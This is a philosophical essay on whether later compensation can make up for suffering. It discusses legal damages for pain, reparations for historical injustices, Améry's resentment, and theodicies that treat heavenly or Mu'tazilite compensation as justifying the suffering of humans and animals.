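Pain is harder to compensate for than lost property. In one of Nozick's examples, someone hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000, and thinks the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger told the same person that he might break their arm in the next month, and would pay $2,000 if he did, the person would spend the month in dread. Nobody would feel such dread if the stranger might instead take their car and pay for it in full.

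Nozick distinguishes two levels of compensation. Full compensation is the smallest amount that would make the victim say afterwards that they are glad the act happened. Market compensation is the amount the victim would have agreed to in advance. Nozick thinks this is almost impossible to work out for frightening acts without actually negotiating.

Both sums are unreliable when the harm is agony. The first depends on the person's later endorsement, which severe suffering can distort. The second may not exist, because some people would refuse any offer. Nozick allows that some injuries may be impossible to compensate for, but he sets that issue aside.

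### Replacing a loss or offering something else

Goodin thinks that indifference curves hide an important difference between having two means to the same end and having two different ends. A traveller may not care whether to take the high road or the low road because both lead to the same town. Another may not care whether to visit Glasgow or Edinburgh because they would enjoy both equally.

*Means-replacing* compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, as when someone who has lost a leg receives an artificial one. *Ends-displacing* compensation helps them pursue other ends that leave them equally well off overall, as in Goodin's example of giving a bereaved person an all-expenses-paid Mediterranean cruise.

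Goodin thinks the second kind is worse because it leaves people as well off as before but *differently* off. It disrupts the unity of their lives by making them replace some of their projects with others. It also overrides their autonomy. If someone sells your house without asking you, getting an exceptionally good price is no defence, even if you would have accepted it.

Even a thief who replaces a stolen bicycle has forced an exchange on its owner. Goodin answers that changing someone's means interferes with their life much less than changing their ends.

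The distinction helps explain a result from a survey by the Roskill Commission, which studied plans for a third London airport. When the commission asked residents what price would compensate them for moving elsewhere, 8% said no price would. Goodin suspects few of them would deny that £5 million would make them better off in some sense. He thinks they meant money could not replace things like lost friends.

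Means-replacing compensation is hard to provide for past pain. The being in the running example wanted the pain to stop during its bad year, and nobody can now give it another means to that end. Doctors may be able to repair lasting damage, but the 10 extra units the being needs to reach its baseline would have to come from other goods. Even with those goods, it could reasonably say that it had not got back what it lost.

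Offering people other goods in place of what they lost can even make things worse. *The Irreplaceability of Place* argues that this may happen when residents of small island states lose their homeland. Goodin still thinks that once people have lost something irreplaceable, ends-displacing compensation, which helps them pursue different ends, is better than nothing.

### What courts pay for pain

Goodin cites a late-1970s survey of eighteen kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in the United Kingdom. Only four or five paid anything for pain or for the loss of a faculty such as sight. In a related study of out-of-court settlements, the average payment for such losses was £973, although nearly 40% of the cases involved permanent disability.

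Radin's *Compensation and Commensurability* (1993) examines how American law handles this problem. Under the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law on injuries, damages for financial losses should put victims in nearly the same financial position they would have been in without the injury. But according to the Restatement, the law cannot restore victims of pain to their earlier position. No scale measures suffering, so an award can correspond to it only very roughly.

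In *McDougald v. Garber* (1989), New York's highest court accepted the "legal fiction" that money can compensate for an injury, because an award may give the victim some solace. But someone in a permanent coma cannot feel solace, and American courts have traditionally awarded damages only for suffering the victim was conscious of. Goodin, however, describes courts that have awarded damages for lost enjoyment to victims too badly brain-damaged to notice the loss. Otherwise, a wrongdoer could pay less by injuring someone more severely.

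Radin distinguishes two ways to understand a payment of $100,000 for a lost arm. One treats the payment as a purchase, as if the victim had sold the arm and should be equally satisfied with the arm or the money. This is close to Nozick's test. The other treats the payment as *redress*, which publicly affirms that the victim had rights and that the wrongdoer was at fault for violating them. Redress doesn't require anyone to believe that the arm was worth $100,000.

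Radin develops the legal scholar Louis Jaffe's suggestion that money can ease a victim's outrage because society values money so highly. Radin adds that when the wrongdoer is a company, it has nothing else significant to give up, because money is the only thing that matters to it.

The two views also lead to different explanations of why people rarely insure themselves against pain. Some economists conclude that people do not think such cover is worth its price, so the makers of faulty products should not have to provide it through damages. Radin suggests that people may reject the idea that money could replace their freedom from pain. The judge Richard Posner also thinks about damages in economic terms, but he supports paying them because companies would otherwise take less care and cause more accidents.

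If a payment only acknowledges a wrong, it is unclear how large it should be. Some reformers want fixed schedules based on past awards and the severity of the injury. One scale for medical malpractice runs from 1, for purely emotional injuries, to 9, for death. Radin notes that some emotional injuries are surely worse than the cuts and bruises at level 2, and that death *ends* suffering.

Radin also asks whether such schedules would encourage people to think of injuries and money as exchangeable, but does not know the answer. But people can rank injuries without setting an exchange rate. Judges give longer sentences for worse crimes without supposing that twenty years in prison equals a murder.

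### Five forms of reparation

The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), adopted in December 2005, cover gross violations of human rights and serious violations of the laws of war. They list five forms of reparation, but the classification by aim in the last column here does not come from them.

| Form | Examples | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
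| Restitution | Restoring liberty, citizenship, homes, jobs and property | Welfare and recognition |
| Compensation | Paying for physical or mental harm, lost opportunities, lost earnings and moral damage | Welfare |
| Rehabilitation | Medical and psychological care, legal and social services | Welfare |
| Satisfaction | Disclosing the truth, searching for the disappeared, apologising publicly, punishing those responsible, commemorating victims | Recognition |
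| Guarantees of non-repetition | Civilian control of the armed forces, independent courts, law reform | Preventing further wrongs |

Restitution can both improve a victim's life and acknowledge the wrong done to them. An exile who has built a good life abroad may gain little happiness from getting their citizenship back, but by returning it, the state acknowledges that it had no right to take it. Guarantees of non-repetition mostly benefit other people, though many victims also want to know that nobody else will go through what they did.

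A single payment can both make good a loss and express regret. Hayenhjelm distinguishes *apologetic* compensation, which expresses regret through an offer of money, goods or services, from compensation that only makes good a loss. If an insurer pays a victim while the wrongdoer denies everything, the victim receives the money without an apology.

According to Hayenhjelm, the dominant view is that compensation cannot fully repair a moral harm unless punishment or an apology accompanies it. Chapman (1991) summarises a stronger view, held by the philosopher Gerald Gaus, that we can compensate people for harms but not for wrongs, so compensation does not restore moral equality between wrongdoer and victim. Gaus's view is most convincing for payments that express no regret. If the wrongdoer's contempt for the victim disturbed the equality, a payment through which the wrongdoer sincerely withdraws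 that contempt seems to restore the equality at least in part.

### Claims that outlive the victims

Descendants of people who suffered a great injustice can argue that they are owed reparation because the injustice harmed them too, or because they have inherited what the wrongdoers owed their ancestors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* treats these as separate arguments for reparations for American slavery.

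*Reparations and Symbolic Restitution* tests the first argument on Robert, a present-day descendant of slaves. On the most common view of harm, slavery harmed Robert only if it left him worse off than he would have been without it. But without slavery his ancestors would probably have met different people and he would never have been born, so there is no life he would have had without slavery to compare with his actual one.

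The philosopher George Sher argued in "Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights" (1981) that claims to compensation also weaken over time. Suppose a law school rejects an applicant because of her race. She may have a strong claim to a place, but a weaker one to everything she would have earned as a successful lawyer, because she would have had to work for decades to earn it. The longer ago a wrong happened, the more the comparison with what would have happened without it depends on things people would have done but did not. On this view, very old wrongs may support only small claims.

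In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron argues that a change in circumstances can supersede an old injustice. For example, one group might steal another's waterhole before a drought dries up every other waterhole in the area. The owners would then have to share their water even if nobody had stolen it, so the thieves may be entitled to keep drinking there. Waldron first developed this argument for land that European settlers took from Indigenous peoples in countries such as New Zealand.

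Even if Waldron is right, the thieves may be entitled only to a share of the water, and only while the drought lasts. Although the drought gives them a reason to stay at the waterhole, they still owe something for the theft, such as an apology. Harrison (2021) argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that a change in circumstances can cancel a claim to get something back without cancelling the claim to reparation.

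The inheritance argument avoids the problem of Robert's baseline. Oxford University Press summarises an example by the philosopher Bernard Boxill, in which Dick steals Tom's bicycle and gives it to Harry. Tom dies and leaves the bicycle to his son Jim. Harry may be blameless, but he must give it to Jim, who doesn't have to show that the theft made his life worse. Boxill argues that slaveholders likewise stole the wealth slaves produced and passed it on to their descendants, so reparation is due to Black Americans.

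If the people who owe this debt refuse to pay it, they also commit a new wrong against the living heirs. Boxill and, in later work, Sher explored this idea. It weakens the objection that the injustice is ancient, because the refusal to pay is recent.

*The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* objects that it is doubtful whether such a claim exists, that its size is uncertain, that we might have to subtract other sums from it, and that it is hard to identify anyone who owes it today. The bicycle example is simpler because the bicycle still exists and Harry has it. But an uncertain amount is not necessarily zero, and courts estimate damages for pain without any scale for measuring it. The United States government, which enforced slaveholders' legal rights, also still exists.

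Heirs can inherit only some of a victim's claims. A slave's claim to unpaid wages could pass to a grandchild like any other debt. A claim to compensation for the slave's pain is different, because paying the grandchild does nothing for the person who felt it. Radin observes that solace cannot pass from one person to another as property does.

### Améry's resentment

Survivors can receive reparation themselves and still find that it doesn't address what matters to them. The Gestapo tortured Jean Améry, an Austrian-born writer, in Belgium in 1943, and he later survived Auschwitz. In "Resentments", an essay in *At the Mind's Limits* (1966), he recalls being made miserable by the easy conscience of a German businessman, who assured him that Germans no longer bore the Jews any grudge and cited the government's generous reparations as proof.

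Améry defended his resentment, though he admitted that it involved the absurd demand that the past be undone. He thought it was only a biological fact that time heals wounds, and that a moral person need not accept a crime just because it is over. He wanted the perpetrators to share his wish that the crime had never happened.

Améry's example is Wajs, a Flemish SS man who beat him with a shovel handle and was later executed by firing squad. Améry liked to think that Wajs, in his last moments, wanted to turn back time as much as he did. If so, Améry was no longer alone with what Wajs had done to him. The beating would have hurt just as much, and Améry might have been no happier overall, but both men would finally have agreed that it was wrong.

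Margaret Urban Walker argues in *Moral Repair* (2006) that wrongdoing damages people's trust that others share their basic standards, and their hope that others will live up to them. If the community then ignores or excuses the wrong, she argues, it abandons the victim a second time. She thinks repair requires others to acknowledge the wrong, hold the right people responsible and reaffirm the broken standards. Linda Radzik argues in *Making Amends* (2009) that wrongdoers must become trustworthy again by improving morally, communicating respectfully with the victim and repairing the harm.

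Both accounts aim at reconciliation, which Améry distrusted. But he objected above all to expecting victims to give up their resentment while the perpetrators gave up nothing, whereas on Radzik's account the wrongdoer must do most of the work. A torturer who dies unrepentant is a harder problem for moral repair. The community can still do much of what Walker describes, but it cannot give the victim what Améry hoped he had received from Wajs.

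Suppose a torturer caused the being's bad year. A lottery win could bring the being up to its baseline, but the torturer would still owe it full amends. A confession and a sincere apology might leave it almost 10 below its baseline, but the torturer would no longer be denying what happened or claiming that the being deserved it. Telling the truth can also end suffering that is still going on, as when a family learns where soldiers buried their son. None of this requires deciding how much happiness would make up for torture, so a government that can never make up for torturing people still has no excuse for refusing to admit that it did.

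## Does compensating someone later make it permissible to let them suffer?

A torturer who later compensates the victim in full and sincerely apologises still had no right to torture them. Yet many religious believers think God does nothing wrong in allowing terrible suffering on earth, partly because those who suffer will be happy forever afterwards. If later happiness can justify the suffering in God's case, believers need to explain why it can't justify the torturer's actions.

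### Heaven and the burned child

"Heaven Swamps Everything" is Maitzen's name for the view that eternal bliss justifies God in allowing any suffering on earth, even suffering that did nothing to bring the bliss about. He tests it on the case of David Rothenberg, a six-year-old American whose father lost a custody dispute in 1983, poured kerosene over him as he slept and set him on fire. David survived with third-degree burns over ninety percent of his body. Eternal bliss would leave him far better off overall, but if he was going to heaven anyway, that bliss was no reason to let him burn.

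The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* quotes the philosopher Stephen Davis, who expects people in heaven to see that their past sufferings "have been overcome and no longer matter". Maitzen suspects that pictures like this make compensation look like justification, because nobody in heaven bears a grudge. The absence of grudges doesn't show that nobody has grounds for complaint, since we can forgive people for things they should never have done. If adults whose parents abused them took drugs that left them with no interest in complaining, the abuse would still have been wrong.

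In *Normative Objections to Theism*, Maitzen (2019) illustrates the distinction between compensating someone for suffering and being justified in allowing it with the example of a child who gets a lollipop after a painful vaccination. The lollipop compensates the child for the pain, but the parents are justified in allowing the injection because it provides immunity. If the injection were useless, a bigger lollipop would not help to justify it.

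Heavenly bliss may not count as compensation for suffering if everyone receives it. In *Assessing a Revised Compensation Theodicy*, Reichenbach (2022) imagines a kidnapper who tortures someone in a society where everybody receives a large sum of money after the age of forty. Because the victim would have received the money without being tortured, Reichenbach thinks it doesn't compensate for the torture, and that the same is true of a paradise that God gives to everyone.

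Suppose heaven is worth 1,000 units to the being in the running example. We can ignore its forty later years on earth because they are the same either way. Whether heaven compensates for the bad year depends on who receives the bliss and why.

| What heaven provides | Total without the bad year | Total with the bad year | If someone prevents the bad year, the being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to everyone | 1,000 | 990 | gains 10 |
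| 1,000 to everyone, plus 25 to the being for its suffering | 1,000 | 1,015 | loses 15 |
| 1,000 only to those who have suffered | 0 | 990 | loses 990 |

If everyone receives the same bliss, the being stays 10 below its baseline. The extra 25 fully compensates it, but God could have given it the 25 without the bad year, for a total of 1,025. Bliss that goes only to those who have suffered can help to justify the suffering, provided that even God could not have given them the bliss in any other way.

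Even an infinite heaven does not make up for the bad year. If two lives are identical except that one contains the bad year, that life is 10 behind after a century and still 10 behind after a billion years, though the loss becomes a tiny fraction of all the good in the life. Both lives have infinite totals, so we can see the difference only by comparing how much good each has accumulated by a given year.

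### Payment with a purpose

Some medieval Muslim theologians saw that compensation alone was not enough to make it permissible to let someone suffer. The Mu'tazilites, a school whose theology centred on God's justice, developed a doctrine of *'iwad*, or compensation. *Suffering in Mu'tazilite Theology* (Heemskerk, 2000) examines the version held by Abd al-Jabbar (died c. 1025), of the school's Basra branch. Gimaret's (2001) review of the book describes compensation as something God's own justice obliges him to grant, in this world or the next.

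Yıldız (2023), in *Theory of Iwad as an Explanation for Gratuitous and Pointless Evils*, explains how Abd al-Jabbar divided suffering into three classes:

- People sometimes suffer because of their own wrongful choices, and nobody owes them compensation for this.
- When one person makes another suffer, the wrongdoer owes the compensation.
- When God imposes suffering to secure a benefit, or as a lesson or warning to the sufferer or someone else, God owes it.

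Mu'tazilites expected the compensation to be greater than the suffering. It is also given because of the suffering, so it passes the baseline test that a heaven for everyone fails. But it does not explain why God imposes the suffering. An employer who pays a man well to dig a hole and fill it in again has not cheated him, but the work is still pointless. The lesson or warning is supposed to give the suffering a purpose.

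The weakest part of the doctrine is the idea that a person's suffering can teach others. Yıldız applies it to the well-known case of the murdered five-year-old girl, and suggests that such suffering may serve as an example or warning. It is hard to think of any lesson that people could learn only from her murder, and even if there were one, God would have used her to teach it.

The Ash'arites, a rival school, mostly rejected the doctrine because they thought nothing could be obligatory for God. Al-Ghazali, one of the most influential of them, held that God can hurt an innocent person and need not compensate them. In a well-known story, possibly a legend, the school's founder, al-Ash'ari, questions his Mu'tazilite teacher about three brothers. One grew up pious and went to heaven, one grew up wicked and went to hell, and one died as a child and received a lesser reward. If the child asks why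 he did not live long enough to earn more, God can answer that he would have grown up wicked. But then the brother in hell can ask why God did not let *him* die young. The story is an objection to the Mu'tazilite belief that God does what is best for each person, which Yıldız identifies as a basis of the doctrine of compensation.

Adams also believed that God has no obligations to human beings, partly because she thought agents have obligations only to those on whom they depend for their existence (reported in Maitzen 2017, *Perfection, Evil, and Morality*). Maitzen objects that we usually think we owe the most to infants and others who depend on us. An Ash'arite could reply that God does not answer to ordinary morality. But if God could torture the innocent without being unjust, his justice gives them no assurance about how he will treat them.

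### Can a purpose and a payment be enough together?

In 2022 the philosopher Seyyed Jaaber Mousavirad defended a similar combination. According to Reichenbach, Mousavirad agrees that bliss in an afterlife gives God no reason to allow evil, and therefore adds that every evil also produces some good on earth. This good can be smaller than the evil and can go to someone other than the sufferer. In one of Mousavirad's examples, God creates a disabled infant so that a parent can grow spiritually, and this is not cruel because God will compensate the infant.

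Reichenbach replies with the example of a kidnapper who promises to pay his victim after the torture. No sum would make this treatment fair. If the kidnapper explained that torture is a chance to develop courage, he would only seem more sadistic. He might also post pictures online so that outraged viewers could improve their characters, but then he would be using the victim merely as a means. Yıldız objects that the kidnapper, unlike God, has no purpose or lesson in mind. That is true of the original case, but in Reichenbach's other two versions the kidnapper does have a purpose, and the torture seems just as wrong.

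Mousavirad would do better to compare God to a state that takes a family's house to build a railway. Neither the payment nor the railway's usefulness is enough on its own to justify taking the house, but a good enough reason and a fair payment may together make it permissible, even if the family refuses to sell. Compensation can therefore be part of a justification. The comparison still does not help much with torture. The state must have no better route for a railway that is worth the disruption, whereas an all-powerful God could bring about the good without the suffering unless that were logically impossible.

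Beaty (2021), in *A Compensatory Response to the Problem of Evil*, quotes a Christian version of the argument by Alexander Pruss. Pruss compares life on earth to the blink of an eye at the start of an infinite life. He argues that we typically have no duty to prevent someone's suffering if preventing it would destroy an important good and we will compensate the person by much more than they suffered. These goods might include free will and the growth of a person's character, which he thinks can be worth great suffering because their benefits last forever.

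Pruss's principle is plausible for minor suffering. A doctor may leave someone with a sprained wrist waiting while operating on another patient, especially if the hospital makes it up to them later. But suppose a guard can stop a man from torturing a child only by shooting through a priceless painting. The guard should shoot, even if he could instead save the painting and give the child a fortune afterwards. Allowing severe suffering requires a sufficiently important good, and a larger payment does little to change how important that good must be.

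Someone could object that Maitzen separates compensation from justice too sharply. In restorative justice, victims and offenders come together to repair harm, and making amends is a way of doing justice. Courts can also award damages for a failure to act, and many victims are satisfied with what they receive. Perhaps God also does justice by compensating people for suffering he did not prevent. This is a reasonable account of what God might owe afterwards, but anyone who accepts it concedes Maitzen's point. A court that awards damages for negligence has found that the defendant should have acted differently, and theists do not want to say that about a perfectly good God.

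### Suffering as a vaccination

Many theists accept a stricter requirement called *theodical individualism*, which holds that God permits undeserved, involuntary suffering only if the suffering itself produces a net benefit for the sufferer. Maitzen supports it with the case of Jack, who is dying in unbearable pain. God allows the pain because nothing else would lead Jill, who has always ignored Jack, to send him a get-well card of her own free will. Jack is pleased with the card, but it is not remotely worth the pain to him. Maitzen thinks God treats Jack unfairly, even if news of his suffering also brings his hospital generous donations.

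This requirement gives God a reason to allow suffering, but it seems to remove our reason to prevent it. Nobody has a duty to stop a painful vaccination that will leave a child better off. If all undeserved suffering likewise leaves the sufferer better off, Maitzen argues, nobody had a duty to stop David's father. Since we clearly do have such duties, Maitzen concludes that a perfect God does not exist.

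Stump replies that it is reasonable for us to relieve suffering because, unlike God, we cannot tell what it will do for a particular person. Maitzen answers that if God guarantees a benefit, we should be most confident of it when the suffering is worst. God might not ensure that a mild headache does someone good, but he would surely ensure a benefit for a child on fire, so we would have the least reason to prevent the worst suffering.

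In *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?*, Lovering denies that a benefit to the victim removes our duty to intervene. Maitzen reports Lovering's view that we should prevent seriously immoral acts even when the victim would gain from them. This seems right, because we should stop a man from beating a stranger even if the stranger would later win a huge sum in court. But Lovering's reply does not cover diseases and earthquakes, where there is no immoral act to prevent.

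Another critic, Jerome Gellman, suggests that God must balance duties to everyone, and so may have to allow suffering that a human bystander ought to prevent. Maitzen (2010), in *On Gellman's Attempted Rescue*, finds it implausible that a perfect being could face conflicting duties, like someone who has promised lifts to two friends in different places at the same time.

Mu'tazilites face a version of this problem too. If God compensates the being with 25 units of wellbeing for a bad year worth −10, anyone who prevents the bad year leaves the being 15 worse off. A heaven that is the same for everyone avoids this, because the being is then better off without the bad year. But such a heaven is no reason for God to allow the bad year.

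### Ivan Karamazov returns his ticket

In Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan tells his religious brother Alyosha about children whom adults have tortured. One is an eight-year-old serf who threw a stone and hurt the paw of a general's favourite dog. The general had the boy stripped and set his hounds on him in front of the boy's mother. Ivan is prepared to believe that everyone will one day be reconciled, and that the mother will embrace the general and praise God's justice. But he refuses to accept this harmony if it requires a child's suffering, and says he is respectfully returning his ticket to it.

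A heaven for the dead boy would answer part of Ivan's protest, since the harmony would then include him. But Ivan also asks what could atone for the child's tears. Sending the general to hell would not help, because the boy has already suffered. Ivan thinks that the mother may forgive the general for her own grief, but that she has no right to forgive him for what her son went through.

Ivan then asks Alyosha whether he would agree to build a world in which everyone was finally happy if he had to torture one small child to do it. Alyosha says he would not. Like the story of Omelas, the question is about what we may do, not only about which world is better. Alyosha answers Ivan's argument by saying that Christ can forgive everything because he gave his own innocent blood for everyone. If so, Christ may have a standing to forgive that the mother lacks, but his forgiveness does not show that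 anyone was right to let the boy die.

### Why not allow any harm that someone pays for?

Nozick asked a similar question about human beings: why not let people cross the boundary of someone's rights whenever they pay full compensation?

One of Nozick's answers starts from the dread people feel at the threat of a broken arm, even when they are promised payment. If such attacks were legal, attackers would pay the people they injured, but nobody would pay the thousands who worried and escaped injury. Their fear comes from the general practice of allowing such attacks, not from any single attacker. Nozick concludes that society has a reason to forbid frightening acts, even if everyone injured would be fully compensated.

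Fear doesn't explain what is wrong with secretly using someone's property and paying for it later. Nozick's objection here is that full compensation lets the person who crossed the boundary keep all the gains. Suppose Ann would sell her boat for $10,000 or more, and Ben would pay up to $15,000. If they bargained, they might agree on $12,500 and gain $2,500 each. If Ben takes the boat and pays full compensation, Ann gets $10,000 and gains nothing, while Ben gains $5,000.

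A larger payment could give Ann her share, but Ben would still have made a decision that was hers to make. Nozick also held that people are ends and not merely means, so we may not use them for our purposes without their consent. He was more willing to allow boundary crossings when nobody could ask the victims in advance, because they were impossible to identify or would cost too much to reach. Even then, he worried about who would get the benefit.

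Nozick's points about fear and bargaining do not apply well to God. Nobody can bargain with God over a childhood illness, and God presumably makes no profit from it. His objection to using people without their consent applies more directly, especially in Mousavirad's example of the infant.

### The man hit by gold

In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with people on a neighbouring island but has no way to contact them. He flies over and drops gold bars worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anyone, but one bar breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall.

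On Nozick's measure, the gold compensates Unlucky many times over. Shiffrin still thinks Wealthy wronged Unlucky and owes him an apology and help with the injury. Unlucky did not need saving from anything, and he never agreed to risk his arm for money.

Shiffrin contrasts this with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious person's arm because there is no other way to save their life. The rescuer acts rightly, although the patient cannot consent. But breaking the same patient's arm to give them a better memory or a higher IQ would be wrong, even if they would later be delighted. Shiffrin thinks preventing a greater harm can justify harming someone without their consent, but giving them a *pure benefit*, one that does not protect them from any harm, usually cannot.

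It can be hard to tell harms from missing benefits. Curing a child's blindness removes a harm, and giving an adult unusually sharp eyesight confers a pure benefit, but many improvements to health and education fall somewhere in between. A pure benefit may also justify a minor injury if it is large enough. Many people would forgive a stranger who scratched their finger while giving them an extra century of healthy life. We could accept these cases and still think that a benefit must be far larger than a prevented harm to justify the same injury.

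On this distinction, God resembles the rescuer if he allows suffering to save someone from hell and had no gentler way to do it, but he is closer to Wealthy if he allows it to make a happy eternity slightly better. Shiffrin herself was writing about having children, which exposes them to serious harms they cannot agree to, for the sake of a life they did not need.

### When later compensation helps

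Later compensation can play an important part in making suffering permissible when the person consents to the exchange. A volunteer may agree to a painful medical trial because the researchers will pay, so the payment is part of the agreement. The volunteer has to agree beforehand, understand what the trial involves and be free to refuse. If the researchers drugged a stranger and asked for consent a year later, even the stranger's sincere gratitude would not show that the researchers had been entitled to begin. Consent also means little when researchers offer a starving person food in return for agony.

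In an emergency, whether an act is permissible depends less on compensation. A surgeon may amputate a trapped miner's leg to save the miner's life, even if nobody compensates the miner afterwards. Compensation may still be fair, especially if the mining company caused the accident, but the reason to amputate is that the miner would otherwise die. If the surgeon could have freed the leg instead, no amount of money would excuse the amputation.

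The case for compensation is strongest when almost everyone gains from taking a risk. Suppose a vaccine gives each of a million people an expected benefit of 0.1, but one of them, whom nobody can identify in advance, will have a reaction as bad as the being's year at −10. Each person's expected loss is 10 divided by a million, or 0.00001, so each has good reason to accept the vaccine. But the person who has the reaction suffers from a programme that benefits all the others. Promising to compensate that person makes the programme fairer, and it may be wrong to require the vaccine without that promise.

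Nozick accepted a similar principle for people whom we *prevent* from taking risks. If we forbid someone with epilepsy to drive because they might have a seizure, everyone else is safer, but that person may be unable to get to work. He held that we may impose the ban because of the danger, but only if the people it protects compensate that person for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis.

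These cases depend on not knowing who will be harmed and on having no safer option. If officials knew which child would have the reaction, they could not justify the risk by that child's good prospects, and they should leave the child out of the programme. A God who knows the future always knows which child will have the reaction.

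## Which victims cannot be compensated?

A later good can compensate a victim only if the victim still exists, receives it, and can benefit from it. For example, a promise to compensate a child for a bad reaction to a vaccine does nothing for the child if the reaction is fatal.

Whether the victim must also connect the good with the suffering depends on what the good is meant to do. Parfit's hospital patient forgets his operation. If a careless surgeon had made the operation worse, the hospital could restore him to his baseline by improving his life without telling him why. But an apology requires a victim who understands it, and so does the kind of defeat Adams describes. A victim who can't understand their suffering might still receive compensation.

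### Do a cow's good and bad moments add up?

Animals seem to meet the three conditions for compensation. A cow that nearly starves one winter can survive, remain the same cow and enjoy ten good summers. Velleman thinks later events can redeem a person's misfortunes, but he denies that the summers could make up for the cow's winter.

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care which series of good and bad moments it has. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that lacks the capacity to care about it. It follows that no series of moments can be good in itself for a cow, although single moments can be.

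Velleman argues that even though the cow cares about the individual moments, this does not make the series good for the cow, because we would still need a rule for combining them. Even the simplest rule, that two equally good moments are worth twice as much as one, is a judgement about value, and nothing in the cow's point of view supports it over any other rule. He concludes that the cow's benefits do not add up to anything, "not even to zero". If so, the cow has no total that could fall below a baseline or return to it. Velleman thinks this also explains why death can harm a person but not a cow, since a cow has no interest in its life as a whole.

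Velleman's view has an awkward consequence for veterinary care. Suppose a vet gives a cow a painful injection that spares it a month of fever. Most people would say that the vet hurt the cow for its own good. On Velleman's view, the injection was bad for the cow when it was given and its health was good for it at many other moments, but the month as a whole was not better for the cow than a month of fever would have been.

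We may also be able to compare lives without choosing an exact rule for combining their moments. If one cow is in agony for a minute and content for ten years, and another is content for a minute and in agony for ten years, any sensible rule ranks the first life higher. We might be unable to say exactly when a cow reaches its baseline, but enough extra good summers would clearly take it past that point.

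Velleman allows that one kind of human life would be worth exactly the sum of its moments. He imagines someone who is semiconscious and inactive from birth to death, so that their life has almost no story. This person doesn't seem to care about their life as a whole any more than a cow does. Velleman could answer that the person still has the capacity to care, whereas a cow could gain that capacity only by ceasing to be a cow. But it is hard to see why an unused capacity should make the person's pleasures and pains add up.

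### Animals in heaven

Many animals die too young to receive any later good that might compensate them. In a sermon from before Darwin's time, the Methodist leader John Wesley suggested that animals would receive "ample amends" after death. *The eschatological dimension of the problem*, which quotes the sermon, distinguishes two kinds of immortality that animals might have: God could remember forever whatever was good in an animal's life, or the animal itself could live again. Only the second could compensate the animal, because a fawn that burned to death gains nothing from being remembered by God.

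Graves, Hereth and John argue in *In Defense of Animal Universalism* that a loving and just God would bring every sentient animal into heaven forever. They think animals can enjoy heaven without understanding it. A shepherd cannot explain to a flock that there is a greener valley, but can lead the sheep there and let them decide whether to stay.

As with people, a heaven that every animal receives would leave a starved deer below its baseline. Hereth (2018) gives a further reason to think the deer needs more, arguing in *Two Arguments for Animal Immortality* that animals who are not moral agents could have existed in a world where they were biologically immortal, so their mortality is itself a harm to them. If that is right, eternal life makes up for the deer's death, and it would need something more to make up for the starvation.

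Trent Dougherty (2016), in *Reply to John F. Crosby's Review*, thinks that bliss alone is not enough to redeem animals. (He is not the Dougherty who devised the pain pump.) Animals suffer from their own perspective, he thinks, so God must also make their lives redeemed as seen from that perspective. God would resurrect them and improve their minds until they could recognise that their lives were a great benefit to them overall. Crosby had suggested that God allows animal suffering partly so that people can show kindness to animals. Dougherty objects that this leaves the animals themselves unredeemed and treats them as mere means.

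Dougherty says he infers this afterlife rather than just assuming it. If a trusted friend invites you to watch a match on a big television, and you learn that the friend had never owned one before, you conclude that the friend must have bought or borrowed one. Similarly, if a good God lets animals suffer without redeeming them in this world, God must plan to redeem them in the next. This inference is reasonable for someone who already trusts God as they would the friend, but someone who doubts that God exists could take the unredeemed suffering as a reason for more doubt.

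Hoggard Creegan, in *Review of The Problem of Animal Pain*, points out that Dougherty adds animals to his theory as a special case. The theory is mainly about how suffering helps people become saints, and animals usually cannot grow through suffering in this way during their lives.

Insects make the difficulty worse. Crummett (2017), in *Ants and the Problem of Evil*, is unsure whether ants can suffer but takes the possibility seriously. Insects may outnumber people by hundreds of millions to one. Most die before maturity, and for many ants the only notable experience may be starving or being eaten. Crummett doubts that ants have the social or psychological sophistication to sympathise with others or act bravely, so we can't easily explain their suffering as an opportunity for virtue. If insects can suffer, Dougherty's account seems to require God to turn vast numbers of them into reflective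 beings.

Compensating ants would require much less, as long as they can enjoy something. An animal that could feel pain but no pleasure could benefit during its life from avoiding pain it would otherwise have felt. But a merely painless afterlife would not compensate it, because it would have felt no pain after death anyway.

### Would it still be the same newt?

Dougherty's proposal raises a problem about identity. Suppose a newt dies in pain, and God turns it into a being that can reflect on its life and judge it worthwhile. If this being is not the newt, God has created a different being that is content and knows about the newt's death, but has given the newt nothing.

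Dougherty borrows one answer from the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus. On this view, all souls are alike and only their bodies limit them, so a newt's soul could do far more in a better body. Dougherty does not try to prove the view, but thinks it is at least as good as its competitors.

Dougherty also compares the newt to a human embryo. Observers who lived much more slowly than us might see an embryo and a 44-year-old man and never guess that one could become the other. He suggests that every animal able to feel pain is at a similarly early stage, waiting for God to transform it.

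Crosby objects that newts would then already be persons, and asks why Christians do not baptise them. Dougherty replies that baptising fish and whales "faces certain obstacles", and leaves open whether an animal that will become a person is one now. He adds that human embryos, unlike other animals, belong to a species that naturally develops towards personhood. This helps to explain why we might treat embryos and newts differently, but it also weakens the comparison between them, because an embryo becomes an adult through normal human growth, whereas a newt would need abilities that no newt ever develops to become a person.

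On Parfit's account of identity, a continuous chain of small changes could link the newt to the reflective being, but the two would have almost no direct psychological connections, such as shared desires or habits. Even if the reflective being counted as the same individual as the newt, a benefit to it might do little to compensate for the newt's pain.

According to *The eschatological dimension of the problem*, the theologian John Schneider also worries that Dougherty changes animals too much. Schneider imagines that God, angels and humans will honour animals as martyrs for their part in evolution, and that the animals need not understand why they suffered. This protects their identity, but it is doubtful whether they would benefit. A dog may enjoy a friendly voice, but it is hard to see what a newt would gain from being honoured.

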